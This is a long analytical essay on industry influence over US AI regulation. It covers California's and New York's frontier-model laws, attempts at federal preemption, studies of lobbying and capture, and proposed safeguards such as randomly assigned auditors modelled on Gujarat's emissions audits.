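Some access costs nothing. Issue One notes that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen have joined a White House advisory council on AI. Any administration would probably want to hear from people who run such companies, whether or not the companies hired lobbyists.

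### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The first major fight was over SB 1047, which the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut these models down and to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes the bill as a narrow intervention that large parts of the industry nevertheless fought "with all their might".

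In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to the legislature that it would support the bill if it was amended. The company wanted the state to punish companies for causing harm rather than for inadequate precautions, and it opposed creating a new agency to oversee them. In August legislators dropped the agency, removed a criminal penalty for false statements and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Wiener said he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals, making this the clearest link between a company's request and a bill's text in the history of these laws.

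Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. Yew and Judge (2025) report in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, also opposed the bill and wanted exceptions for open-source models throughout it.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, and so could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. Industry pressure may have mattered, but start-ups, some academics and several Democratic members of Congress had also asked him to veto it. He also had reason to worry about California's economy, which depends heavily on technology companies. Because he could stop the bill by himself, its opponents only needed to convince him.

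Newsom asked a group of academics to propose something better. One of its leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047 and had a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz. In June 2025 the group published a report recommending rules that relied mainly on transparency, though it also favoured independent assessment. Wiener based SB 53 on the report, and Newsom signed it that September. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents within 15 days.

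Legislators also made SB 53 milder before passing it. They removed a requirement for independent audits and limited the most extensive duties to companies above the revenue threshold. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before its final passage. OpenAI had asked California to treat companies as compliant if they met comparable federal or European commitments. The final law gives OpenAI part of what it wanted by letting the state accept a federal standard in place of its own rules on reporting incidents. But the changes could have happened without any lobbying, because lawmakers often try to avoid duplicate reporting and Wiener needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed his last attempt.

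### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act by large majorities in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign it until December, on the condition that legislators amend it. The amended version differs a great deal from the one they first passed.

| Law | Companies covered | Central duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed | Trained a model with over 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100m | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | 10% of the model's training cost, more for repeat violations |
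| SB 53, as signed | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties above $500m revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1m per violation |
| RAISE, as passed | Over 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100m | Don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | $10m, then $30m |
| RAISE, as amended | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties above $500m revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1m, then $3m |

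The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the penalties by nine-tenths. They kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's, and added an office in the state's financial regulator. According to press reports at the time, Hochul had first proposed replacing almost the whole text with California's.

This looks like stronger evidence of capture than the history of SB 53, because the bill the state's legislators passed is a plausible guide to what the state would otherwise have done. Technology companies lobbied against that bill. In November, a month before Hochul signed, Leading the Future announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly. Hochul was about to run for re-election herself.

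But New York governors routinely demand amendments before they sign, and legislators know it, so they may have passed a stricter bill than they expected to become law. Matching California's law also saves companies money, and it doesn't hurt the public if California's law is good enough. About a week before Hochul signed, President Trump had signed an order threatening to sue states over their AI laws. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result, but their approval is weak evidence of why she wanted it.

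Not every state law has changed in the companies' favour. In July 2026, Illinois went further than either state by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### Attempts to override the states

A federal law that overrode state AI rules would spare companies from fighting those rules in each state. Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the power of big technology companies, lists Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft among those pushing for such a law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate Republican leaders tried to save the ban by tying it to broadband funding, and then by shortening it to five years.

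The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had withdrawn her support before the vote, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025). Tennessee has a law that protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and many Republican governors and state attorneys general also objected to losing their powers. The margin makes the defeat look more decisive than it was, because even the ban's main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once the compromise with Blackburn had collapsed.

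Supporters tried again that autumn but failed to attach a ban to the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order setting up a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some broadband money and told his advisers to draft a law for Congress that would override conflicting state rules. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the order's effect depended on courts, Congress and states being cautious.

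Companies' money, the real cost of complying with many different laws, or the administration's belief that regulation would help China catch up could each explain why the idea kept coming back. Its failures are more informative, because most of the industry and the president supported the change and Congress still didn't pass it. Baumgartner and colleagues' research on lobbying would lead us to expect this, since the companies were trying to change the law instead of blocking a change.

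By December 2026 the bills under discussion had moved in the opposite direction. That month, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described three federal proposals that had not yet become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards of its own.
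- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump could veto any of these bills. A company that dislikes them therefore again has the advantage of needing only to block legislation, not pass it, and bills this strict may partly be opening positions for negotiation. Public hostility to AI, the industry's poor results in the 2026 elections and alarm at what the newest models can do could all explain why legislators have become bolder.

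### What researchers have found

These laws are too few and too recent for the statistical methods researchers have used to study contributions and lobbying. Studies of capture in AI policy mostly rely on interviews, documents and news reports.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. None of the experts then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

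| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of technology executives and experts | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

AI companies set the agenda partly by warning that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China, and by steering discussion towards technical details. A former congressional staffer compared debating those details with a company to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Even if the critic has a good point, the company knows far more about the numbers and can always produce new ones.

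Most of the experts interviewed feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none, and only three interviews raised the possibility of companies using regulation to hold back competitors. Most didn't think American policy was already captured. The experts disagreed about what the policy should achieve, naming 14 different goals, which makes capture harder to identify.

The interviews record what informed outsiders believed, which may differ from what worked. They also predate every law and veto discussed here. Donations ranked low partly because the AI super PACs didn't yet exist, and one expert correctly expected donations to grow. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, compiled a longer list of methods from news coverage of major AI events. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*,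 they found 27 patterns of corporate capture, which resemble the methods of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The list is a useful guide to what to look for, but it can't be used to estimate how often the methods succeed, because journalists report the attempts they notice.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract every source cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. It tested part of a common worry, that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence nobody else can match. For comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Businesses were no more likely than other organisations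 to cite their own work, but when they did, almost two-thirds of it was research that had not yet been peer reviewed.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the view that public comments alone are a means of capturing regulators through information. That seems right within the study's limits, but the number of citations is a poor measure of an information advantage. A developer that describes an unpublished test of its own model may cite nothing and yet tell the agency something no university could. The businesses in the study also included many that don't develop frontier models. And companies can reach officials in ways that leave no comments to count, such as private meetings.

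### Safety research as an argument against law

Companies can also influence regulation through their safety work. Yew and Judge argue that safety tests, open-source releases and methods for aligning models with human values can steer governments towards voluntary standards. A company's own safety policy, for example, may leave a legislature with less to demand. Yew and Judge call this backburning, after the firefighting practice of deliberately burning a strip of land so that a larger fire has no fuel when it gets there.

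Their best example concerns evaluations, the tests that developers run to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities. Several companies have promised to add safeguards if a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold, which is reassuring only if the tests are reliable. When governments propose binding rules, however, companies often reply that the science of testing is too young. In his letter on SB 1047, Amodei called its immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point to the federal government in 2023. Together, these positions imply that companies can rely on tests that are not yet good enough to base a law on.

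The two positions can be consistent, because a company can revise a bad test in a week and a legislature may take years to do the same. Yew and Judge don't claim that the safety work is useless or that the companies are insincere. This makes their argument fair but hard to test, since an honest company working with an immature science would behave in much the same way. If companies keep finding new reasons to postpone binding rules as testing improves, the suspicion becomes more reasonable.

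SB 53 partly fits their account. The voluntary policies didn't prevent legislation, and the law made published safety frameworks compulsory. But each company still writes its own framework, and the leading developers already had one.

### The charge that developers buy weak rules

Critics of the industry think the three premises of the capture argument all apply to developers who want less regulation. The first, that these developers have unusually strong reasons to spend, is hard to dispute, because the original RAISE Act could have kept a company from releasing its most valuable product. The usual reply is that developers spend very little on lobbying for companies of their size. But as the contest model showed, a firm without a well-funded opponent doesn't need to spend much.

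The second premise, that the spending changes policy, has some support. SB 1047 died, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act became weaker, after companies objected to them. Defenders of the companies can point to another explanation in each case, and to the industry's failure to override the states. The clearest instance of influence doesn't involve much money. Anthropic first lobbied the federal government in March 2024, by Issue One's account, and a few months later it changed SB 1047 with a detailed letter. Legislators may have found the arguments convincing, or they may have wanted the support of at least one leading developer, which a small non-profit with equally good arguments couldn't have offered.

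Critics support the third premise, that the public would have chosen differently, by citing surveys in which most Americans want AI regulated. Such surveys don't measure whether people would prefer a $10 million penalty to a $1 million one. Polls on SB 1047 itself are no better evidence, because their results evidently depended mostly on their wording. A poll commissioned by a supporter of the bill found 77 percent of Californians in favour, while one for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found 28 percent.

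The charge is therefore plausible but unproven, and it is strongest for the RAISE Act. To test it further, a researcher would need the drafts and correspondence from Hochul's office between June and December 2025, which would show who asked for each change and what reasons they gave.

### The charge that safety rules shut out rivals

Other critics accuse developers of seeking regulation for their own benefit. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The idea goes back to Stigler, who argued that industries seek regulation to keep competitors out. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues more generally that laws written for one technology tend to entrench the companies that already lead it, because those companies are the best organised and will shape the rules. He would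 rather rely on general law, such as liability for harm and rules against fraud.

An established developer could gain from costly rules because they take a larger share of smaller competitors' revenue. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million and 0.01 percent for one with $50 billion. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because this costs them little and forces competitors to match it. Anthropic had published a safety framework two years before SB 53 required one, which puts it in the same position as Giant Food in Maryland, which lobbied for a health care law it already satisfied.

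The reply is that these laws would make a poor barrier to entry. A new company has few or no duties under them until it has trained an enormous model, and most of the duties apply only once it also has $500 million in revenue. By then it has overcome a much bigger obstacle, the cost of computing. One economist told Wei and colleagues that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" to billion-dollar training runs. The laws most burden Anthropic's largest competitors, which can easily afford to comply.

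Anthropic's documented requests on SB 1047 made the bill milder, so its influence did not always make the rules stricter. It did endorse SB 53, but California's legislature had passed a much tougher bill a year earlier, so legislators evidently didn't need Anthropic to persuade them to regulate. Most of Anthropic's spending on elections and federal lobbying came after California and New York had acted.

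Rules that help the largest companies may still be worth having if they prevent serious accidents. Someone who thinks the accidents are imaginary will see only the harm to competition, and much of the argument over Anthropic's motives is about whether the danger is real. A company can sincerely believe in a danger and also profit from the response to it. The charge that Anthropic supports rules out of self-interest would be more convincing if the company pressed for lower thresholds, or for duties that only a company with its methods could meet. Its support for export controls is harder to judge, because limits on chip sales to China serve a security purpose but also hold back Chinese competitors.

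The charge would also be stronger against some of the federal bills. Requiring approval before release, as the MONITOR Act would, can cause long delays, and established companies with experienced lawyers and good relations with the regulator would cope with them best. Other groups might also capture such a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and many others, who could press a central regulator to hold AI back. The rules could then be too strict even if no developer wanted that.

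Both charges could be true of the same law. A law that makes companies publish and follow safety plans they write themselves could be too weak to prevent an accident and still cost a newcomer more than it costs the leaders. Developers who disagree about almost everything else could all accept such a law, and OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the amended RAISE Act.

### What the government can do to one developer

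Governments can also put heavy pressure on a single developer, as the Defense Department did in early 2026. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a company's products out of military contracts. Congress had created the powers behind this label mainly with foreign suppliers in mind.

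The department acted under two laws, and courts have ruled differently on each. Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* reports that on 26 March Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in northern California, temporarily blocked the designation. In August the court found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

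The government has reason to worry if its military depends on a model whose behavior a private company can change. But the department could have dealt with that by buying from another company, which would have hurt Anthropic much less than an official label that may also drive away other customers.

The dispute makes it difficult to believe that Anthropic has captured the federal government, even though it was outspending OpenAI on lobbying at the time. It also suggests that a developer might spend money on politics to protect itself. Fotak and colleagues found that companies which had given to the losing party were less likely to get relief from Trump's tariffs. An AI company that sees what happened to Anthropic may donate, or drop a safety condition from a contract, mainly to avoid the same treatment, though its spending would look like an attempt to buy favours.

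The federal bills of December 2026 would also let officials decide, company by company, whether to block an AI model. Officials could block a model because it is dangerous or because its maker has annoyed the president. In either case, the company would have billions of dollars at stake and therefore a reason to try to change their minds.

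## Safeguards against capture, and how they would apply to AI developers

Governments have tried many safeguards against capture, but each addresses only some of the ways money influences the rules.

| Route | Safeguard | Usual way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts to candidates | Contribution limits, public funding | Lobbying and outside spending |
| Election and ballot advertising | Donor disclosure | Groups that don't name their donors |
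| Jobs for former officials | Cooling-off periods | Advising clients without registering as a lobbyist |
| Evidence that only the firm can supply | Auditors and experts the firm doesn't choose | Limits on what they can see |
| Decisions about one firm | Fixed triggers, published reasons | Triggers that go out of date |

### Contribution limits and vouchers

Some of the best evidence that contribution limits work comes from Colombia, where the limit in a mayoral race depends on the size of the town. Saad Gulzar, Miguel Rueda and Nelson Ruiz compared towns just above and just below the population cut-offs. Where the limits were looser, the winner's donors received more public contracts. This fits the American evidence on tariff exemptions, which are also decisions about one firm. Limits seem to matter less for whole industries. When American states restricted corporate contributions, Fouirnaies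 and Fowler found little change in how insurers fared.

A company that reaches a contribution limit can also spend its money elsewhere. *Spillovers from Regulating Corporate Campaign Contributions* (Fremeth, Richter and Schaufele, 2018) studied 950 large American companies. When a company's PAC gave a candidate the maximum, which was then $10,000 per two-year cycle, its chief executive gave that candidate an extra $123 on average. Companies that reached the maximum for at least one candidate also spent $549,000 more on lobbying in that cycle, or $1.6 million more by another estimation method.

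The limit probably didn't cause all of that. The lower figure is about 55 times the cap, which is a lot to spend in place of giving one candidate a few thousand dollars more. A company with an important bill before Congress would give the maximum to a key legislator and hire more lobbyists anyway. Fremeth and colleagues found that spending on research, advertising and dividends didn't also jump at the limit, but a bill could raise a company's political spending without affecting any of those. They call their results partial correlations. At the least, the companies most constrained by contribution limits already spend heavily on lobbying, which has no limit.

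Since 2017, Seattle has tried to make candidates less dependent on large donors by giving residents four $25 vouchers each, which they can give to candidates for city office who accept limits on private money. Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen compared Seattle with other cities in Washington and California. They found that the vouchers increased the number of donors by about 350 percent and the number of candidates by 86 percent, and that incumbents did worse.

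Vouchers don't limit outside spending, though. In 2018 Seattle's council passed a tax on large employers, then repealed it within a month after Amazon and other companies backed a campaign to put it to a public vote. The next year Amazon gave about $1.5 million to a committee supporting seven business-friendly council candidates, five of whom lost. Vouchers may have helped their opponents respond, but Amazon's spending had also become a campaign issue.

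### What the First Amendment leaves

One way to weaken a super PAC's threats is to give extra public money to any candidate it attacks, but the Supreme Court struck down a system like this in *Arizona Free Enterprise Club v. Bennett* (2011). In Arizona, when a privately funded opponent and outside groups together spent more than a set amount, a publicly funded candidate received roughly a dollar for each further dollar, up to a ceiling. The Court ruled against this by five votes to four because people might spend less on their own speech if it triggered money for the other side. A government can still give candidates public money in advance, but it has to guess how much they will need.

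The Court also rules out caps on independent expenditures and on ballot campaigns, so disclosure is the main safeguard left for both. Eight of the nine justices accepted disclosure rules in *Citizens United*. Some evidence suggests that these rules help. Ridout and colleagues found that naming a group's donors made its attack advertisements less effective, and Abby Wood and Douglas Spencer found that making donors' names easier to look up deterred very few donors.

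Disclosure fails if the record names a group that passed the money along instead of the original donor. A law that Arizona voters approved in 2022 requires groups that spend heavily on campaign advertising to trace large gifts back to whoever originally earned the money. A similar federal rule could reveal who besides Anthropic funds Public First. But disclosure doesn't prevent groups from using their money to threaten legislators, because a group that wants to be feared will willingly publish the size of its reserves.

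Maine went further in November 2024, when 74.9 percent of its voters approved a cap on gifts to super PACs. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maine describes the cap as $5,000 a year to any one PAC for independent expenditures in state and local races. Marc Andreessen's $25 million gift to Leading the Future was 5,000 times that limit.

A judge blocked the law in July 2025, relying on *Citizens United*. In *If not now, when?*, Lessig (2026), a law professor who campaigns for the cap, argues that courts have misread that decision. *Citizens United* concerned groups that spend money without coordinating with a candidate. But a donor to such a group can still talk to the candidate, and so could promise the group $10 million in return for a vote. Equal Citizens (2025), the group Lessig founded, told the appeals court that the law is therefore an ordinary contribution limit.

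The argument is logically strong, but Lessig acknowledges that five other appeals courts followed *SpeechNow*. The justices who struck down party spending limits in June 2026 also seem unlikely to welcome it. A federal appeals court heard arguments over Maine's limits in Boston on 29 July (Miller, 2026, *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*), and no ruling had appeared by early December. Even if Maine wins, a billionaire could still buy advertisements directly. The cap would mainly stop donors from pooling their money in a group whose name is more appealing than their own.

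Montana is trying to use corporate law instead. Its voters approved Initiative 194 on 3 November 2026 with 65 percent of the vote. The initiative rests on the argument that states create corporations and decide their powers, so a state can withhold the power to spend on elections. According to the Montana Secretary of State's *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194 (I-194)*, it covers companies, non-profits, trusts and trade associations, including those from other states that do business in Montana. A violator loses the right to do business in the state.

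Some non-profit corporations and the state Republican Party sued on election day to overturn the Montana initiative, according to Winger's *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative* (2026). They say that the law restricts their speech and that its terms are too vague, TriplePundit's *Montana, Michigan and More U.S. States Vote to Kick Big Money Out* (2026) reports. One legal expert said in Bloomberg Government's *Dark Money Critics Wield Corporate Law Against Citizens United* that even this Supreme Court might hesitate to turn corporate law into a First Amendment matter.

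Precedent is against Montana. Justice William Rehnquist made much the same argument about state-created powers in *Bellotti* in 1978, but in dissent. In 2012 the Court struck down Montana's earlier ban on corporate election spending, which dated from 1912. A federal judge has also permanently blocked important parts of a narrower Maine law against election spending by companies under foreign governments' influence, according to *Free Speech For People’s Statement on the Federal District Court* (Erikson, 2026).

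If Montana's law survives, it will restrict companies but not their owners. Meta could no longer spend company money on the state's elections, but Greg Brockman of OpenAI could still spend his own. The gap matters for rules on a single person or firm because Brin, Musk and Moroun all gave as individuals.

### The auditors in Gujarat

Election spending is so hard to limit that it may be more practical to design regulators that money can't easily influence. A randomised experiment in India provides unusually good evidence about one part of that design.

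The state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit yearly audits of their emissions since 1996. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to test what would happen if plants no longer chose and paid their own auditors.

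They put about half of 473 plants under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random 20 percent of the pollution readings, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Plants in the old system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings. Auditors in that system reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59 percent, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Those who worked in both systems at the same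 time reported more honestly in the new one.

Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 28 percent, and the dirtiest ones cut it most. Gujarat adopted the reform in January 2015.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment. The regulator's power to punish probably mattered too. In the year before the study, almost 10 percent of the plants had temporarily lost their water or electricity, which gave the others good reason to care what an honest auditor would report.

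### Who will audit the AI developers

Illinois's new law, SB 315, will require yearly audits with financial arrangements similar to those in Gujarat's old system. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's results. But an auditor who writes a harsh report could lose next year's contract, and the audit provisions don't require anyone to repeat a sample of the work.

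The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer can insist that the auditor view them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer may also redact the report before giving it to the state, though it must describe and justify what it removes. The auditor checks whether the developer follows the law and its own safety framework, and whether its internal controls are adequate, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

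Illinois could move towards Gujarat's reformed system fairly easily. It already plans to charge large developers the cost of administering the law, and it could collect audit fees in the same way. It could also assign auditors from an approved list and pay a second team to repeat some of the auditors' tests.

The results might be less impressive than in Gujarat. Random assignment does less if only three firms are qualified and all of them hope to sell the developers other services. Experts also still disagree about how to test whether a model is dangerous, whereas inspectors can measure particulates with standard equipment. The maximum fine for a first violation is small, at $1 million, or 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers. An honest report might affect a developer more through bad publicity or a later lawsuit than through the fine.

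### A regulator with its own staff and evidence

A federal AI regulator would have the same problem on a larger scale. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX. After two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, congressional investigators found cases where Boeing employees acting for the agency had known of safety concerns and not passed them on.

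To avoid this, an AI regulator would need access to the models, enough computing power to test them and a right to see the developer's internal results. It would also need staff who can understand the findings. Ordinary federal pay scales stop at around $200,000 a year, and AI companies pay leading researchers many times that. The three federal proposals of December 2026 all call for evaluations, so any of them could fail for lack of staff even if the law gave the regulator strong powers.

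Most people with the skills to regulate AI have worked for a developer or will want to later. The usual safeguard is a cooling-off period, which makes former officials wait before lobbying or joining a company they regulated. The prospect of a job can make officials lenient towards a future employer. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But future jobs can also encourage officials to be tough. Ed deHaan and colleagues studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission and found that those who later left for private law firms generally pursued cases more aggressively, perhaps to show their skills.

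There is less evidence on the waiting periods themselves. Bruce Cain and Lee Drutman found that after Congress tightened its rules in 2007, fewer of the senior staff it covered became lobbyists soon after leaving. This suggests the rules delayed such moves, but it doesn't show that they affected policy, and a former aide's old boss may still be in office a year later. A two-year wait would also harm an AI researcher's career far more than a lawyer's, because the field changes so quickly. The government could pay officials during the wait, which would be expensive but better than having no experts. It should also require them to sell any shares in an AI developer before they start their government jobs.

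The SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside companies, where they would see much more than an agency that relies on written reports. But evaluators who work alongside a company's staff may start to adopt the staff's views. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, limits how long each can stay at one site. An AI regulator could do the same, although it would have only a handful of companies to rotate evaluators through.

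Stable funding matters because a legislator who can't change a rule may still cut the budget of the agency that enforces it. Fees from industry avoid this problem, but they become dangerous when a company can take its fees to another regulator. Washington Mutual, a bank that failed in 2008, supplied 12 to 15 percent of the revenue of its federal regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, and could have switched to another. If six to eight developers split Illinois's costs equally, each would pay a similar share. But they can't choose a different regulator, and if one left the state, the others would have to cover its share.

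Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed another safeguard in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They would give a public-interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with the firm and the same right to take the firm to court. The firm might try to capture the group too, so rival groups should be able to compete for its place. The closest American examples are the offices that many states fund to represent electricity customers. Fremeth and two other economists found that regulators tended to allow electricity companies lower returns where these offices existed. But legislatures can cut the offices' budgets, as Ohio's did sharply in 2011, eight years before House Bill 6. A similar group for AI would need security clearances and technical staff, so it would need public money to participate effectively.

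### Several overseers instead of one

When there is a single regulator, a company has only one body to influence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes several private overseers, which the government would authorise and supervise. A developer that opted in and met its overseer's standards would get protection from some lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The overseers would compete on cost and methods, and could update their standards faster than a legislature.

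The proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but developers would still choose who oversees them, as Gujarat's plants did. Overseers check one another better when the company can't choose between them. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues studied American banks that federal and state supervisors inspect in turn, on a schedule the banks don't control. Federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. A bank that had won over its state supervisor would still be inspected by the federal one.

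Several states already regulate AI developers, which is a reason to be wary of a federal law that overrides all their rules. SB 315 sensibly lets a developer comply by following designated federal rules instead, but only if those rules are at least roughly as strict and also require independent audits. The drawback of separate state rules is duplication, and companies have a fair complaint if three states ask for the same information in three formats.

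### When one developer is far ahead

All of these safeguards weaken if one company builds much more capable models than anyone else. Regulators often check a company's claims against what its competitors do. If one developer says a safety measure is impossible and another already uses it, the regulator has reason to doubt the first. A developer with no close competitor can say that such comparisons don't apply because its model is unlike any other, and it may be right.

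Outside auditors would have less relevant experience, and the regulator would have fewer places to recruit from. The regulator might even need the leading company's own model to check that company's work. The government could also come to depend on the company for defence or economic growth, and a threat to delay a release or withhold a model would then be much more effective than any campaign contribution.

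It would help to build up the regulator's access and staff while competitors still exist and disagree. The law could also require a developer to let independent researchers examine a model before its release, and to keep records that a regulator could study later with better tools. These measures reduce the developer's information advantage, but they don't substitute for a competitor that has its own reasons to object.

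### Rival donors as a check

Public First's money may ease the problem of unequal spending. A well-funded rival was the firm's most dangerous opponent in the contest model, and Public First may make some legislators less afraid of Leading the Future. The money also pays people to read bills and answer the industry's claims, which helps even when it changes no votes.

Opposing donors can check each other only on issues where they disagree. Anthropic supports transparency rules and export controls that some other companies oppose, but the changes it requested to SB 1047 were closer to what its competitors wanted. If every developer prefers to choose its own auditor, none of them has a commercial reason to fund a campaign for random assignment. The same goes for a tax on AI companies or a long pause in development. The public could lose on these issues while heavy spending by both sides on other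 issues makes the fight look balanced.

Anthropic could also stop giving, or change its mind about regulation if it became the leader. If Public First campaigned for a bill that Anthropic opposed, that would be good evidence that the group is independent. Money from foundations, unions or many small donors would make the check more reliable, but these groups face the free-rider problem that Olson described.

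### The case against insulating a regulator

Protecting a regulator from companies can also protect it from voters. If officials have secure funding and are hard to remove, a mistaken rule may last for years. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate found evidence that accountability helps the public: household electricity prices were lower in American states that elect their utility regulators than in states that appoint them. But elected regulators need campaign money, and states with elected insurance commissioners were the possible exception to Fouirnaies and Fowler's findings.

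American regulators may not be very well insulated in any case. In 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several commissions that Congress had designed to be independent. The three federal proposals would put the AI regulator in the Commerce Department, under a secretary the president can dismiss. That department ran the steel and aluminium exemptions, where contributions made no difference, but its secretary led the administration's work on the Detroit bridge. The procedures the regulator would have to follow are therefore a better guide to its insulation than the choice of department.

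Officials might favour one company or retaliate against another, as one court found they had against Anthropic. Fixed triggers reduce both dangers. If the law requires certain safeguards for any model with a certain measured ability, officials have less room to help or punish a particular company. But triggers based on a model's characteristics go out of date, which is why *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues for regulating the companies that build the leading models instead. A fixed number also gives companies a reason to land just below it. Under the old system in Gujarat, auditors reported nearly three-quarters of plants as just within the particulate limit, when only 19 percent actually were.

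Some discretion is therefore unavoidable, especially when a new model can do something nobody planned for. A law could let officials block a release at once but make the order expire after, say, 30 days unless an independent panel agreed with it. Officials would have to give written reasons, explain why they had treated any similar model differently and publish a log of their contacts with the companies. Some of the reasons would have to stay secret, because a description of how a model could help build a weapon might itself be dangerous. A judge and an inspector general with security clearances could still read them.
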